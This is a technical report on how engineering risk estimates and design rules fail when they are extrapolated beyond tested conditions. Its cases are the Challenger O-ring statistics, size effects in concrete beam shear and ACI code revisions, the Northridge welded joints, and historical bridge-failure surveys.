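The logistic model is log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT, where p is the chance that one primary ring suffers distress and T is the joint temperature in °F. The fitted a and b are the values that make the observed record most probable. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156 for the 23 flights, with six primary field-joint rings on each. In this model, every 10°F of cooling multiplies the odds of distress by about 3.2.

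| Joint temperature (°F) | Chance of distress per ring | Expected number of six |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5% | 0.3 |
| 60 | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53 | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31 | 82% | 4.9 |

The slope is uncertain even if the model is right. Its standard error is 0.047, so 10°F of cooling could multiply the odds by anywhere from 1.3 to 8 (95% range).

Every earlier shuttle with distressed O-rings returned safely, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at no less than 13% at 31°F, and said that waiting for 60°F would have lowered it, to no less than 2%. To express their uncertainty about the risk at 31°F, they calculated a distribution with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

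### From a burnt ring to a lost shuttle

A committee reviewing shuttle safety published a similar calculation in 1988, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, and set out each step. It offered the calculation only as an illustration of the method. For one joint to fail, the first ring has to erode, gas has to blow past it, the second ring has to erode, and the second ring has to fail. With q for the chance of the last step, the committee's estimate for one joint at 31°F was

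0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × q = 0.079 × q

and for at least one of six joints it was 1 − (1 − 0.079q)⁶.

Only the 0.95 comes from a regression on temperature. The other two estimates are observed frequencies. Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 eroded primary rings in field and nozzle joints (0.292), and the second ring had eroded in 2 of those 7 cases (0.286). There was no flight data for estimating q, because no second ring had ever failed.

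| Chance that an eroded second ring fails (q) | Chance of losing the shuttle |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 39% |

In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer called the second ring's chances in a field joint a "jump ball", which would suggest a q of about one half. The committee did not choose a value for q. For a q of 0.25 it gave a 90% interval of 1 to 12%. That interval is probably too low, because the committee's own best estimates multiply to 11%, near the top of the range.

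A more serious weakness is that the committee let temperature affect the chance of erosion but used the same blow-by probability, 0.292, for eroded rings at every temperature. It had found no statistically significant effect of temperature on blow-by among those rings, but with only 24 of them, most from warm flights, it could easily have missed an effect. Thiokol's tests had already shown that cold rubber springs back much more slowly, which should make blow-by more likely. *Challenger*'s joint was leaking smoke within a second of ignition, so blow-by was probably the step that mattered most.

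### Extrapolating to 31°F

The estimate for the first step, ring damage, also depends on how analysts count damage. The University of Toronto compares two textbook versions of the data from the same 23 flights. At 31°F, one gives an 82% chance of damage per ring and the other gives 99%. The National Academies' committee counted erosion but not blow-by alone, so the warm flight of October 1985 no longer counted as damaged. The committee's estimate was 95%, with a 90% interval from 50 to 100%.

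All of these figures assume that the logistic curve continues below 53°F, where there are no flights to check it. Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal (1991), in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*, discussed this difficulty two years after the original article. It is easy to construct rules that fit all 23 flights exactly as well as the logistic curve and disagree completely at 31°F:

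| Behaviour below 53°F | Chance of distress per ring at 53°F | At 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| The logistic curve continues | 26% | 82% |
| The risk levels off | 26% | 26% |
| Every ring is damaged below 50°F | 26% | 100% |

No statistical test on the flight data can distinguish between these rules, because they differ only at temperatures where no shuttle had flown. If we assume only that colder temperatures never reduce the chance of distress, we can use the chance at 53°F, estimated from the flights, as a lower bound for the chance at 31°F.

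Thiokol's four ground firings at 40 to 52°F, which left the field joints undamaged, are hard to reconcile with the logistic curve. Each motor has three field joints, so the curve predicts about five distressed O-rings among the twelve and only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of none. Either the curve is badly wrong below 53°F or the ground motors differed from the ones that flew.

Tufte dismisses these firings as barely better than nothing because the motors never flew. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) think the firings strained the joints more than a launch does, because a motor lying on its side sags out of round and bounces against its straps for the full two minutes of the burn. If that is right, the lack of damage is strong evidence against the curve. But the hand-packed putty could also explain the lack of damage, whatever the temperature. An analyst has to know what causes the damage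 before deciding which firings belong in the regression.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, reject logistic regression for this problem, which they describe as an enormous extrapolation. They start from Bayes' theorem, which is valid at any temperature, while a logistic curve may not be. Experts supply a prior probability of damage and judge how the other inputs should change outside the range of the data. The model then gives a probability of damage for each assumed strength of the temperature effect, and the decision-maker can use one of these or a lower bound.

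This is more transparent than building the assumption into the shape of a curve, but it still requires the assumption, and the experts disagreed about that assumption in January 1986. Boisjoly and Mulloy would presumably have supplied very different inputs.

### Leak-check pressure

The pressure used to test the joints for leaks changed between flights, as did the temperature. Before each launch, crews pumped air between the two O-rings to check that they sealed. Robison and colleagues explain that at the original pressure of 50 pounds per square inch (psi), the putty could hold back the air and hide a faulty first ring. NASA raised the pressure in the field joints to 100 psi and then to 200. But the higher pressure could also push the first ring out of its sealing position or blow holes in the putty, causing the damage that engineers later found.

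In the National Academies' flight table, field joints had anomalies on one of the seven flights checked at 50 psi (counting the one whose boosters sank), neither of the two at 100 psi and six of the 15 at 200 psi. That looks like a strong effect of pressure. But all four of the coldest flights came after the change to 200 psi, so pressure is a confounder, a second possible cause that varied along with the first. Splitting the 23 flights with known results by both variables helps to separate them:

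| Leak-check pressure | Flights with distress below 66°F | At 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or 100 psi | No flights | 1 of 8 |
| 200 psi | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

The higher pressure made little difference among the warm flights. Among the flights at 200 psi, the cold ones did much worse, so the change in pressure does not fully explain the temperature trend. The committee's regression also showed a clear effect of temperature and no significant effect of pressure.

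The data do not establish that pressure was harmless. The committee's 90% interval is consistent with the increase in leak-check pressure from 50 to 200 psi having multiplied the odds of erosion by 11, or having cut them to about a sixth. No flight combined cold weather with a low-pressure leak check, so the data also cannot show whether cold did so much damage only because the check had already disturbed the ring or the putty. This uncertainty hardly mattered for the launch decision, because crews had checked *Challenger*'s joints at 200 psi too. It mattered a great deal for fixing the joint, since lowering the pressure and waiting for warm weather are very different remedies.

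The putty was another suspected cause. Its formula had changed after a ban on asbestos, and it behaved differently in humid Florida and dry Utah. Robison and colleagues say that Thiokol's engineers asked to test the putty but did not get approval. There is no record of the putty's condition on each flight, so no regression can include it.

### The dispute over the charts

Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argues that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but failed to show the evidence for it. None of their 13 charts showed both damage and temperature for every flight. One chart listed the damage without temperatures, and another gave temperatures for four ground motors and two flights, leaving out 92% of the flight temperatures. The charts also concentrated on blow-by, which had occurred in the field joints on only two flights. This left the engineers open to the objection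 that one of the two had been warm.

Tufte's own plot shows a severity-weighted damage score for every flight. The flight at 53°F scores 11, and no other scores more than 4. He extends the temperature scale down to 29°F, which is 5.7 standard deviations below the average temperature of earlier launches. He believes that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such a plot.

Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart of O-ring damage against temperature. Boisjoly, one of the four authors, had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received nothing. The engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights. To calculate the rest, they would have needed to know how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. Boisjoly had an interest in this defence, but it is specific, and Tufte does not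 show that the engineers had the missing figures.

Their objection that Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures is less convincing, because the National Academies list the same values as joint temperatures.

Robison and colleagues also defend the focus on blow-by, because it shows that a ring failed to seal, whereas a ring can erode and still seal. At 53°F, the escaping gas left the grease jet-black along 80 and 110 degrees of the circumference of two joints, while at 75°F it left light grey traces along 30 and 40 degrees. This is a good argument about the mechanism, and the accident supports it. Tufte has the better statistical argument, since two flights with blow-by cannot establish a trend. Robison and colleagues accept that the engineers' inference was weak on formal grounds.

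The engineers relied on more than a correlation. A Thiokol insider's account quoted in *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) describes a chart in which Boisjoly showed how cold would weaken every factor that helped the joint seal. Robison and colleagues present the recommendation against launching as a refusal to fly beyond past experience, which two flights and a plausible mechanism were enough to justify.

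A full plot would have strengthened the case against launching, but might not have stopped the launch, because Mulloy could still have cited the ground firing at 40°F. Its main use would have been to justify a delay. Unless cold helped the joint, waiting for warmer weather would not have made the O-rings more dangerous, and by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's estimates it would have cut the risk from 13% to 2%.

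The same figures give little support to Thiokol's proposed limit of 53°F, the temperature of the worst flight so far. Even 60°F was not safe, since a 2% risk on each flight means a 64% chance of losing at least one shuttle in 50 launches. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until someone had found and fixed the fault, but they did not say so that night because NASA had already decided in August to keep flying.

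## Laboratory tests of large concrete beams and welded steel joints

Engineers can cast concrete beams at several depths and load each one until it breaks, whereas nobody could repeatedly launch a shuttle at 31°F to settle the argument about the O-rings. Engineers have run these beam tests since the 1960s, and the results contradict a rule that the American Concrete Institute (ACI) introduced in 1963 and did not correct for deep slabs until 2019.

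### Shear failure and the 1963 rule

Concrete resists squeezing well but cracks when stretched. A loaded beam sags, which stretches its lower side, so builders put steel bars there. The concrete around the bars still cracks, but the bars hold it together. The load also tends to shear the beam, sliding one part down past the next. The combination of stretching and shear makes vertical cracks lean towards the load as they rise and become diagonal. If a diagonal crack opens far enough, the beam breaks along it.

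Stirrups are vertical steel bars that cross the diagonal cracks and stop them from opening. Most beams have them, but builders often leave them out of thick slabs and foundations to save work. *Development of the One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19* (Kuchma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes how concrete members carry shear force without stirrups. Most of the force crosses through the uncracked concrete at the top of the beam and through the rough, interlocking faces of the crack. The lengthwise steel bars and the last threads of concrete across the crack carry the rest.

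The simplest form of the 1963 rule is

V = 2 × √f × b × d

V is the shear force in pounds that the concrete can carry, f is its crushing strength in pounds per square inch (psi), b is the width of the beam in inches, and d is its effective depth in inches, from the top of the beam to the centre of the bars. A 12-inch-wide beam made of 4,000 psi concrete can carry about 30,000 pounds if d is 20 inches and 61,000 pounds if d is 40 inches. Doubling d doubles V because the shear stress at failure (V divided by b × d) is 126 psi in both cases.

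The number 2 in this empirical rule was fitted to test results and works only in pounds and inches. According to *Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020), the beams in those tests had an average effective depth of 13 inches. Only 10% of all shear tests have used members with an effective depth of more than 24 inches, and only 4% have gone beyond 39 inches. Meanwhile, buildings have grown, and the 73-storey Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles stands on a concrete slab 17 feet 9 inches thick, about 16 times the average depth in the original tests. Its designers allowed for the effect of size, although the 2014 edition of the ACI code did not require it.

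### Tests on deeper beams

*How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?* (Kani, 1967) compared four series of beams at the University of Toronto that were similar except for their depths of 6, 12, 24 and 48 inches. The deepest beams had a safety factor about 40% lower than that of the small ones, and Kani expected it to fall further at greater depths.

Five years later, *Shear Strength of Large Beams* (1972) reported that, in tests of 15 beams between 6 and 40 inches deep, size had little effect when the beams were true scale models of one another. This differs from the earlier result, but the two may not conflict. In a true scale model, the stones in the concrete are scaled down too, whereas builders use much the same gravel in thin and thick slabs. The 1972 paper acknowledged that engineers could not always design beams in which the effect was small, and it gave separate advice for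 other beams.

Japanese engineers then tested much larger beams. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (1986) used results from large beams to revise an earlier formula, making the shear stress at failure inversely proportional to the fourth root of the depth. Shioya, Iguro and colleagues (1990), in *Shear Strength of Large Reinforced Concrete Beams*, also found that this stress falls gradually as depth increases. The largest beam in the Japanese tests, 3 metres (10 feet) deep, is hard to compare with most laboratory beams because it carried an evenly spread load and some of its steel bars stopped short of the ends.

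The deepest specimen tested so far is a strip of slab 4 metres deep, 25 centimetres wide and 19 metres between supports, which Collins and his colleagues at Toronto first described in 2015. It weighed 48 tonnes and took three truckloads of concrete. A narrow strip can represent a wide slab because width hardly affects the stress at which it fails. Three earlier Toronto specimens of the same depth, about 0.25, 1 and 3 metres wide, had failed at nearly the same stress. The team also used concrete from the first truckload to cast a companion specimen 30 centimetres deep, with the same ratios of span to depth and steel to concrete.

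The small beam failed at a shear stress of 149 psi, 2.8 times the 53 psi at which the large one failed. Before the test, the team had invited academics and practising engineers to predict the failure load. Half of the 66 entries were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high.

| Method | Load at which the 4-metre slab should fail (kN) | Ratio to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 685 | 1.00 |
| ACI code, 2014 edition | 2,615 | 3.82 |
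| ACI code, 2019 edition | 394 | 0.58 |
| Canadian code | 675 | 0.99 |

The figure of 3.82 slightly exaggerates the old rule's error. The slab's own weight used up part of its strength before loading, so an error in the total strength becomes a larger error in the additional load it can carry. Measured by shear force, the rule overestimated the slab's strength by a factor of about 2.6 and the companion specimen's by less than 10%.

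The slab also gave almost no visible warning. It had sagged by only about a centimetre at its greatest load, whereas the shallowest beam in the Toronto series had sagged more than ten times as far in proportion to its span.

Stirrups remove most of the problem. The Toronto team had put the minimum amount of stirrups in the shorter part of the slab. They clamped the broken part together and loaded the specimen again, and it carried 2,161 kN. Part of the gain came from the shorter distance between load and support, so an earlier pair of Toronto beams with an effective depth of 1.9 metres is a fairer comparison. The beam without stirrups failed at 66 psi and the beam with them at 141 psi.

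### Fracture energy or crack width

Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, explains the size effect by the energy that a crack needs in order to grow. A loaded beam stores energy, as a stretched spring does. When a crack advances, the concrete beside it relaxes and releases some of that energy. The relaxed region is larger in a larger beam, but tearing a square inch of concrete takes the same energy, G, in any beam. In simplified form, the crack can grow when

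(s²/E) × (p × D + q) = G

Here s is the stress on the beam, E is the stiffness of the concrete, D is the depth of the beam, and p is a number that depends on its shape. The length q is set by the zone of fine cracking ahead of the main crack, which has roughly the same width in every beam. Solving for s gives

s = s₀ / √(1 + D/D₀)

where s₀ = √(G × E/q) and D₀ = q/p. Bažant and Kim (1984), in *Size Effect in Shear Failure of Longitudinally Reinforced Beams*, took this approach to shear.

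If D is much smaller than D₀, the stress at failure is almost constant, as in the 1963 rule. If D is much larger, the stress falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth, so doubling the depth adds only 41% to the total strength. As depth increases, the mechanism that governs failure therefore changes gradually from the strength of the concrete to the growth of a crack. The ratio D/D₀ is a dimensionless group that hardly varied in the tests behind the 1963 rule.

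The Toronto engineers start from the width of the cracks. Near the middle of a beam's depth, the distance between cracks grows roughly in proportion to the depth. It was 21 centimetres in the small companion and 2.6 metres in the large slab. With fewer cracks to share the stretching, each one has to open wider. Just before failure, the widest crack in the companion measured 0.2 mm and the widest in the slab 0.9 mm. A wider crack has less contact between its faces, so it transmits less force. Collins and colleagues give the greatest shear stress that can cross it, in megapascals (MPa), as

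0.18 × √f / (0.31 + 24w/(a + 16))

In this formula f is also in MPa, w is the width of the crack in millimetres and a is the size of the largest stones. For the concrete in the slab, a crack 0.2 mm wide can transmit 2.5 MPa, a crack of 0.9 mm about 1.1 MPa and a crack of 3.3 mm only 0.4 MPa. The section that broke needed 0.4 MPa. After the load peaked, the team measured widths of up to 4.5 mm along the crack that failed, which agrees with this part of the account.

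The size terms in the two accounts give similar results at the depths laboratories have tested. The table compares them with the Japanese fourth-root rule, with each stress shown relative to its value at a depth of 10 inches. The figures for Bažant's law use a D₀ of 10 inches, and those for the Toronto formula are for stones at least an inch across and steel that is equally stretched at every depth.

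| Effective depth (in) | Bažant | Toronto, size term only | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 157 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

At 33 feet, Bažant's law predicts over 60% more strength for a slab than the Toronto term does. More fundamentally, a thicker slab is always stronger under Bažant's law, even if the gain is small for the concrete added. In the Toronto formula, the stress eventually falls in proportion to the depth, so the total strength approaches a ceiling and extra concrete adds weight but almost no strength. The two formulas would diverge at greater depths if the slabs all had the same proportion of steel, because a deep slab then fails with its steel less stretched and its cracks narrower than the table assumes.

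The 4-metre slab test fits both Bažant's law and the Toronto account. Bažant's law with a D₀ of 10 inches implies that the slab's stress at failure should have been 0.36 of the companion's, and the measured ratio was 0.35. The Canadian formula, which comes from the Toronto account, was within 2% of the failure load. The test counts against the fourth-root rule, which implies a ratio of 0.51. However, *Prediction of Shear Strength of Reinforced Concrete* (1996) noted some discrepancy between Bažant's law and the tests then available, mainly for large specimens. Computer models can simulate deeper beams than laboratories can test, and *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement* found falling stresses in simulated beams from 1 to 4 metres deep. But a simulation depends on assumptions about how concrete cracks, and the two sides disagree about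 those assumptions.

### The 2019 formula

For members with less than the minimum amount of stirrups, and no load along their length, the ACI's 2019 code replaced the old rule with

V = 8 × k × ρ^(1/3) × √f × b × d

where ρ is the area of the steel bars divided by b × d. The size factor, k, has the form of Bažant's law:

k = √(2/(1 + d/10))

with d in inches and k never more than 1. At 10 inches, k is √(2/2) = 1.00. At 40 inches it is √(2/5) = 0.63, and at 157 inches, √(2/16.7) = 0.35. The Toronto series allows a rough check, because the last column below shows how far the old rule was out at each depth:

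| Effective depth (in) | k | Measured strength ÷ strength under the 2014 code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 74 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 151 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The new formula also gives a lower strength for members with little steel. If the bars make up 1.6% of the section, 8 × ρ^(1/3) is 2, as in the old rule. At 0.5%, which is more typical of a thick slab, it is only 1.37. For a slab with 0.5% steel and an effective depth of 40 inches, the calculated strength is therefore 43% of what the simple 1963 formula gave.

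### Why the change took half a century

Kani published his results 52 years before the ACI adopted a size factor. The test database helps to explain the delay. Kuchma and colleagues compared the codes with 784 tests of beams without stirrups. On average, the beams were 1.51 times as strong as the old simple formula predicted. The code multiplies calculated shear strength by 0.75 as a safety margin, and only 6.2% of the beams fell below that reduced value. The average was high because most of the beams were small, but a committee could easily conclude from these figures that the rule was conservative. The weakness became obvious only in a plot of the same results against depth, which showed that some of the deeper beams had failed at less than half of their calculated strength.

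The 2019 formula has almost the same average, 1.44, but only 0.5% of the beams fall below 0.75, so most of the improvement comes from reduced scatter.

Engineers also disagreed about what should replace the rule. When the ACI's committees asked for proposals in 2014, they received ten, which the proposers then merged into six. The methods already in use could give results that differed by more than a factor of two for the same beam. This was a better reason to debate the form of a new rule than to keep one with no size factor. European engineers had included depth in their formula by 1992, and the Canadian building code and the American highway bridge code had changed by 1994. Collins and Kuchma (1999), in *How Safe Are Our Large, Lightly Reinforced Concrete Beams, Slabs, and Footings?*, warned that the ACI method could be very unsafe for such members, but the ACI took another 20 years to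 change its rule.

The old rule worked well enough for most of what people built, which probably mattered as much as the theoretical dispute. It is sound for small beams, and the ACI still permits it for beams with at least the minimum stirrups. Correcting it also cost money. Makers of precast manholes, vaults and tanks complained about the new size factor. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* says the factor cuts calculated shear strength by about 30 to 40%, especially in lightly reinforced sections.

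The ACI relaxed the formula in its 2025 edition. Taylor and Zeisler explain in a later *Code Update* that the committee returned to the 2014 equations for basement walls, cantilever retaining walls, nearly rigid shallow foundations, and pile caps with closely spaced piles. Pile caps are the thick blocks that join a building to its piles. StructurePoint (2026), a software company, says that closely spaced piles let the concrete carry its load by arching, which makes it stronger in shear than the general formula allows.

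The committee also set a lower bound on the calculated strength of the concrete, to bring the formula closer to the test data. Wherever this bound applies, strength is proportional to depth, as in 1963 but with a smaller constant. Neither Bažant's law nor the Toronto account supports that proportionality for very deep members. The 4-metre slab failed at a stress of about 0.67 × √f, so any bound above that would overstate its strength. Shortly before this change, Aguilar, Popok and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Evaluation of ACI 318 Strength Reduction Factor for One-Way Shear*, had found that large members without stirrups still fell short of the target reliability under the 2019 formula, and had asked for more tests of large beams and slabs.

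### The Wilkins depot and the Concorde overpass

In August 1955, part of the roof of a warehouse at the Wilkins Air Force Depot in Shelby, Ohio, collapsed when its concrete beams failed in shear. The beams were 3 feet deep, had no stirrups where they broke, and were carrying little more than the weight of the roof. They failed at a shear stress of about 70 psi, although the code then allowed 90 psi in everyday use.

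To investigate, the Portland Cement Association tested models 1 foot deep. These held until about 150 psi, so the design appeared adequate. When the laboratory also pulled the models lengthwise, to simulate a roof prevented from shrinking, their strength fell by half, and the investigators blamed shrinkage and temperature changes. That explained the whole shortfall, so nobody needed to ask whether a beam three times as deep might be weaker.

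The 2019 size factor suggests that depth would have reduced 150 psi to a little over 100 psi. That is still well above 70 psi, so the investigators were probably right that the roof was under tension, but they overstated the tension's role in the collapse. Their models, like the beams in the later database, were too small to show the effect of depth. The collapse made the research behind the 1963 rule more urgent, and engineers then fitted the rule largely to beams about the size of the models.

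The overpass that carried the Boulevard de la Concorde over a motorway in Laval, Quebec, stood for 36 years before part of it fell on 30 September 2006, killing five people. The break occurred in a thick slab without stirrups that projected from the abutment and supported the end of the deck. In 2007, a commission of inquiry under Pierre Marc Johnson found three main physical causes: the designers had detailed the steel badly, the builders had put some of it in the wrong place, and the poor-quality concrete could not withstand repeated freezing. The commission listed the lack of stirrups as a contributing cause, along with poor waterproofing and damage during repairs in 1992.

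The collapse is weak evidence for the size effect. A slab whose only problem was its depth should have been in most danger when it first carried its full load, not after decades of frost. The collapse is better evidence that stirrups matter. A crack had probably been growing inside the slab for years, and stirrups across it would have given the slab another way to carry the load. The code of the 1960s allowed the designers to leave them out.

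### Welded joints in the Northridge earthquake

Test specimens for steel-framed buildings in California differed from the real structures in a similar way. In a moment frame, the beams and columns are rigidly joined, and the frame resists an earthquake by bending. Engineers wanted the beams to yield near the columns, because steel that stretches absorbs energy without breaking. Workers usually welded the beam's top and bottom flanges to the column on site and bolted its web, the upright plate between the flanges, to the column.

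Egor Popov and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had tested joints of this kind around 1970, with beams 18 and 24 inches deep. Many of the specimens bent back and forth well past the yield point before they broke. By 1988 the building code used in California allowed the joint without a test of each new size. Meanwhile, designers were saving money by putting fewer rigid frames in each building. The remaining frames needed heavier beams, and beams 30 to 36 inches deep became common.

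A magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Northridge, in Los Angeles, on 17 January 1994. None of the welded steel frames collapsed, but inspectors later found cracked joints in more than 100 buildings. Many of the cracks had started at the weld on the beam's bottom flange, in some cases with little sign that the beam had yielded first. Laboratories then tested the same type of joint with beams up to 36 inches deep, and several of the joints also broke early.

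Depth matters partly because of geometry. If a beam bends through an angle θ over a yielded length L, its flanges stretch by about θ × depth/(2L). For an illustrative angle of 0.02 radians and yielded length of 20 inches, the strain is 0.9% in an 18-inch beam and 1.8% in a 36-inch one. Deep beams also tend to have thicker flanges, which need larger welds, and thick steel cracks more readily because the surrounding metal keeps it from stretching. Charles Roeder and Douglas Foutch reviewed the earlier tests in 1996 and found that joints with deeper beams could bend less before they failed.

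The welds had serious faults of their own. Fabricators had commonly used a weld metal with little resistance to cracking. They left in place the steel strip that supports the molten metal, and the gap behind it acted as a notch where cracks could start. The beam's web obstructed the weld at the bottom flange, so the welder had to stop and restart in the middle, where flaws were hardest to detect. The beams were also often stronger than specified, so the welds had to carry more load before the beams yielded.

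In December 1993, a month before the earthquake, Michael Engelhardt and Abdul Husain published tests of joints on beams no more than 24 inches deep. The results varied widely and several joints broke early, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The weld defects were probably the more direct cause, and greater depth made the joints less able to withstand them. The American steel code now requires the beam in a qualifying test to be at least 90% as deep as the one in the building, and sets rules for the weld metal and for removing the backing strip.

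## Historical surveys of structural failures

Engineers study the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the Comet and *Challenger* because they failed, so these cases cannot show how often a design rule fails outside its tested range. *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), by the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, is the best-known attempt to find a wider pattern. They argued that major bridges had repeatedly failed for the same underlying reason, and noticed that the failures came about thirty years apart.

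### Five dates

Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents and picked out a few in which a well-established type of bridge had failed.

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee had cast-iron girders nearly 100 feet long, with wrought-iron ties that engineers thought provided extra strength. But the ties squeezed and bent the girders, which buckled sideways in 1847. The government inspector disliked the design and had virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to work.

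The Tay Bridge in Scotland was a long line of iron trusses. Its highest spans collapsed in a gale in December 1879, taking a train down with them. The engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have hit the bridge that night.

The Quebec Bridge was going to be the longest cantilever bridge in the world, with arms reaching out from each side to carry the main span. In 1907 its compression members buckled during construction, and only 11 of the 86 workers on it survived.

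The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, designed for static wind loads, collapsed in 1940. In 1970, two bridges made of hollow steel boxes, at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne, collapsed during construction. Their steel plates buckled because they were slightly out of shape and welding had left stresses in them.

Sibly and Walker thought the designers had provided all the strength that accepted practice required. They blamed the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". As the designs grew, a factor that had mattered little in early examples of each type came to determine whether the bridge stood, which this report calls a change in the governing mechanism. They added that engineers had forgotten where their methods came from and how far they were valid, and that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between generations.

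The Dee, Tacoma and box-girder failures fit this description well, but the Tay fits it badly. Henry Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) notes that none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built, and that the president of the court of inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained. Its designer underestimated the wind, but wind was a familiar load. Quebec is a mixed case, since the bridge was only about 5% longer than the successful Forth Bridge, and a royal commission found the work disorganised. The principal consulting engineer never visited the site.

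### How much the interval proves

The gaps between the five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that every gap is between 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 4,000. This would be strong evidence of a regular pattern if the five cases had not been hand-picked.

Suppose instead that someone picks five failures from a list of 20 with random dates. There are 15,504 possible sets, and on average about four of them will be as evenly spaced as the thirty-year series, though not necessarily at thirty-year intervals. An 1894 survey by the Swiss engineer Edouard Elskes, which appears in *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016), alone listed 42 collapses of iron bridges between 1852 and 1893. The thirty-year series includes only one bridge from those years, the Tay.

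Sibly's doctoral thesis was mainly about failures that came from extending existing procedures to new situations, and he selected large metal bridges that seemed to fit that description. The Tay Bridge shows how much judgement this selection involved. Because he was looking for such failures, his cases cannot be used to estimate how common they are. He and Walker offered the interval between failures as a point for discussion, not as a serious finding.

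One explanation for the interval is that each disaster pushes engineers towards a new type of bridge, which they treat cautiously until a later generation grows overconfident. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* describes trusses replacing the Dee type, cantilevers replacing trusses and suspension bridges replacing cantilevers. The Tay disaster led directly to the cantilevered Forth Bridge, but Roebling's suspension bridge at Niagara was carrying trains in 1855, half a century before the cantilevered Quebec Bridge collapsed. If each type began at a different time and developed at its own pace, it is hard to see why their failures would be evenly spaced.

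### The forecast for 2000

Petroski tested the pattern in 1993 by forecasting that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000. In these bridges, straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck. His reasons were sensible. In an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, he explains that engineers had intended such bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but that by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000. The cables had also begun to vibrate unexpectedly, often in the rain.

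No cable-stayed bridge failed in this way, but two footbridges swayed and were closed. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. People push sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their footsteps, and the designers had not allowed for this. Both bridges had a natural sideways frequency close to that of the pushing. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more.

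In 2004 Petroski argued that the footbridges fulfilled his prediction. They are good examples of the mechanism that Sibly and Walker described, because a load that hardly mattered on shorter, stiffer footbridges had become the critical one. There had been warnings, since crowds had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987.

The two footbridges are weak confirmation of the forecast. Petroski had expected a catastrophe in a different type of bridge, but neither footbridge fell, and the London one reopened in 2002 after engineers fitted dampers. If an unexpected movement that needs a repair counts as a failure, the vibrations of the Pont de Normandie in the 1990s and of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in 1939 also count. Including all such cases would fill the gaps between the five dates, and the thirty-year interval would disappear.

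The predicted date was also flexible. After a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in August 2007, Grayson (2007) asked Petroski whether this was the predicted disaster in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*. Petroski replied that 2007 "might still be in the range". If a failure can come seven years early or late, about half of all years fit the prediction. Petroski later ruled Minneapolis out because the plates joining the bridge's members were too small, an ordinary error. He expects the next failure around 2030 and still thinks a cable-stayed bridge is the most likely candidate.

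### What usually causes failures

Surveys of failures by cause cover many more cases and do not select for a particular kind of failure. Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, investigated about 800 cases of failure supplied by insurance companies and concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of them. Hauser (1979), in *Lessons From European Failures*, reviewed what appears to be the same investigation and reported that few structures fail in use.

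*Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, compares 741 more recent Dutch cases from three sources. The percentages below exclude cases where the type of error was unknown. Force majeure means an event nobody could reasonably have prepared for.

| Source | Cases | Error in design, construction or use | Faulty material | Force majeure and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
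| Building-trade newspaper | 401 | 83% | – | 17% |
| Confidential reports | 189 | 100% | – | 0% |
| Arbitration awards | 151 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Terwel and colleagues attribute about 90% of failures to human error. In the three sources combined, about 8% of the classified cases fall in the last column. Some of those involve unexpectedly heavy rain, snow or traffic, and a few involve a phenomenon that practising engineers did not know about. For example, designers had specified a kind of stainless steel for swimming pools before most of them knew it was unsuitable there.

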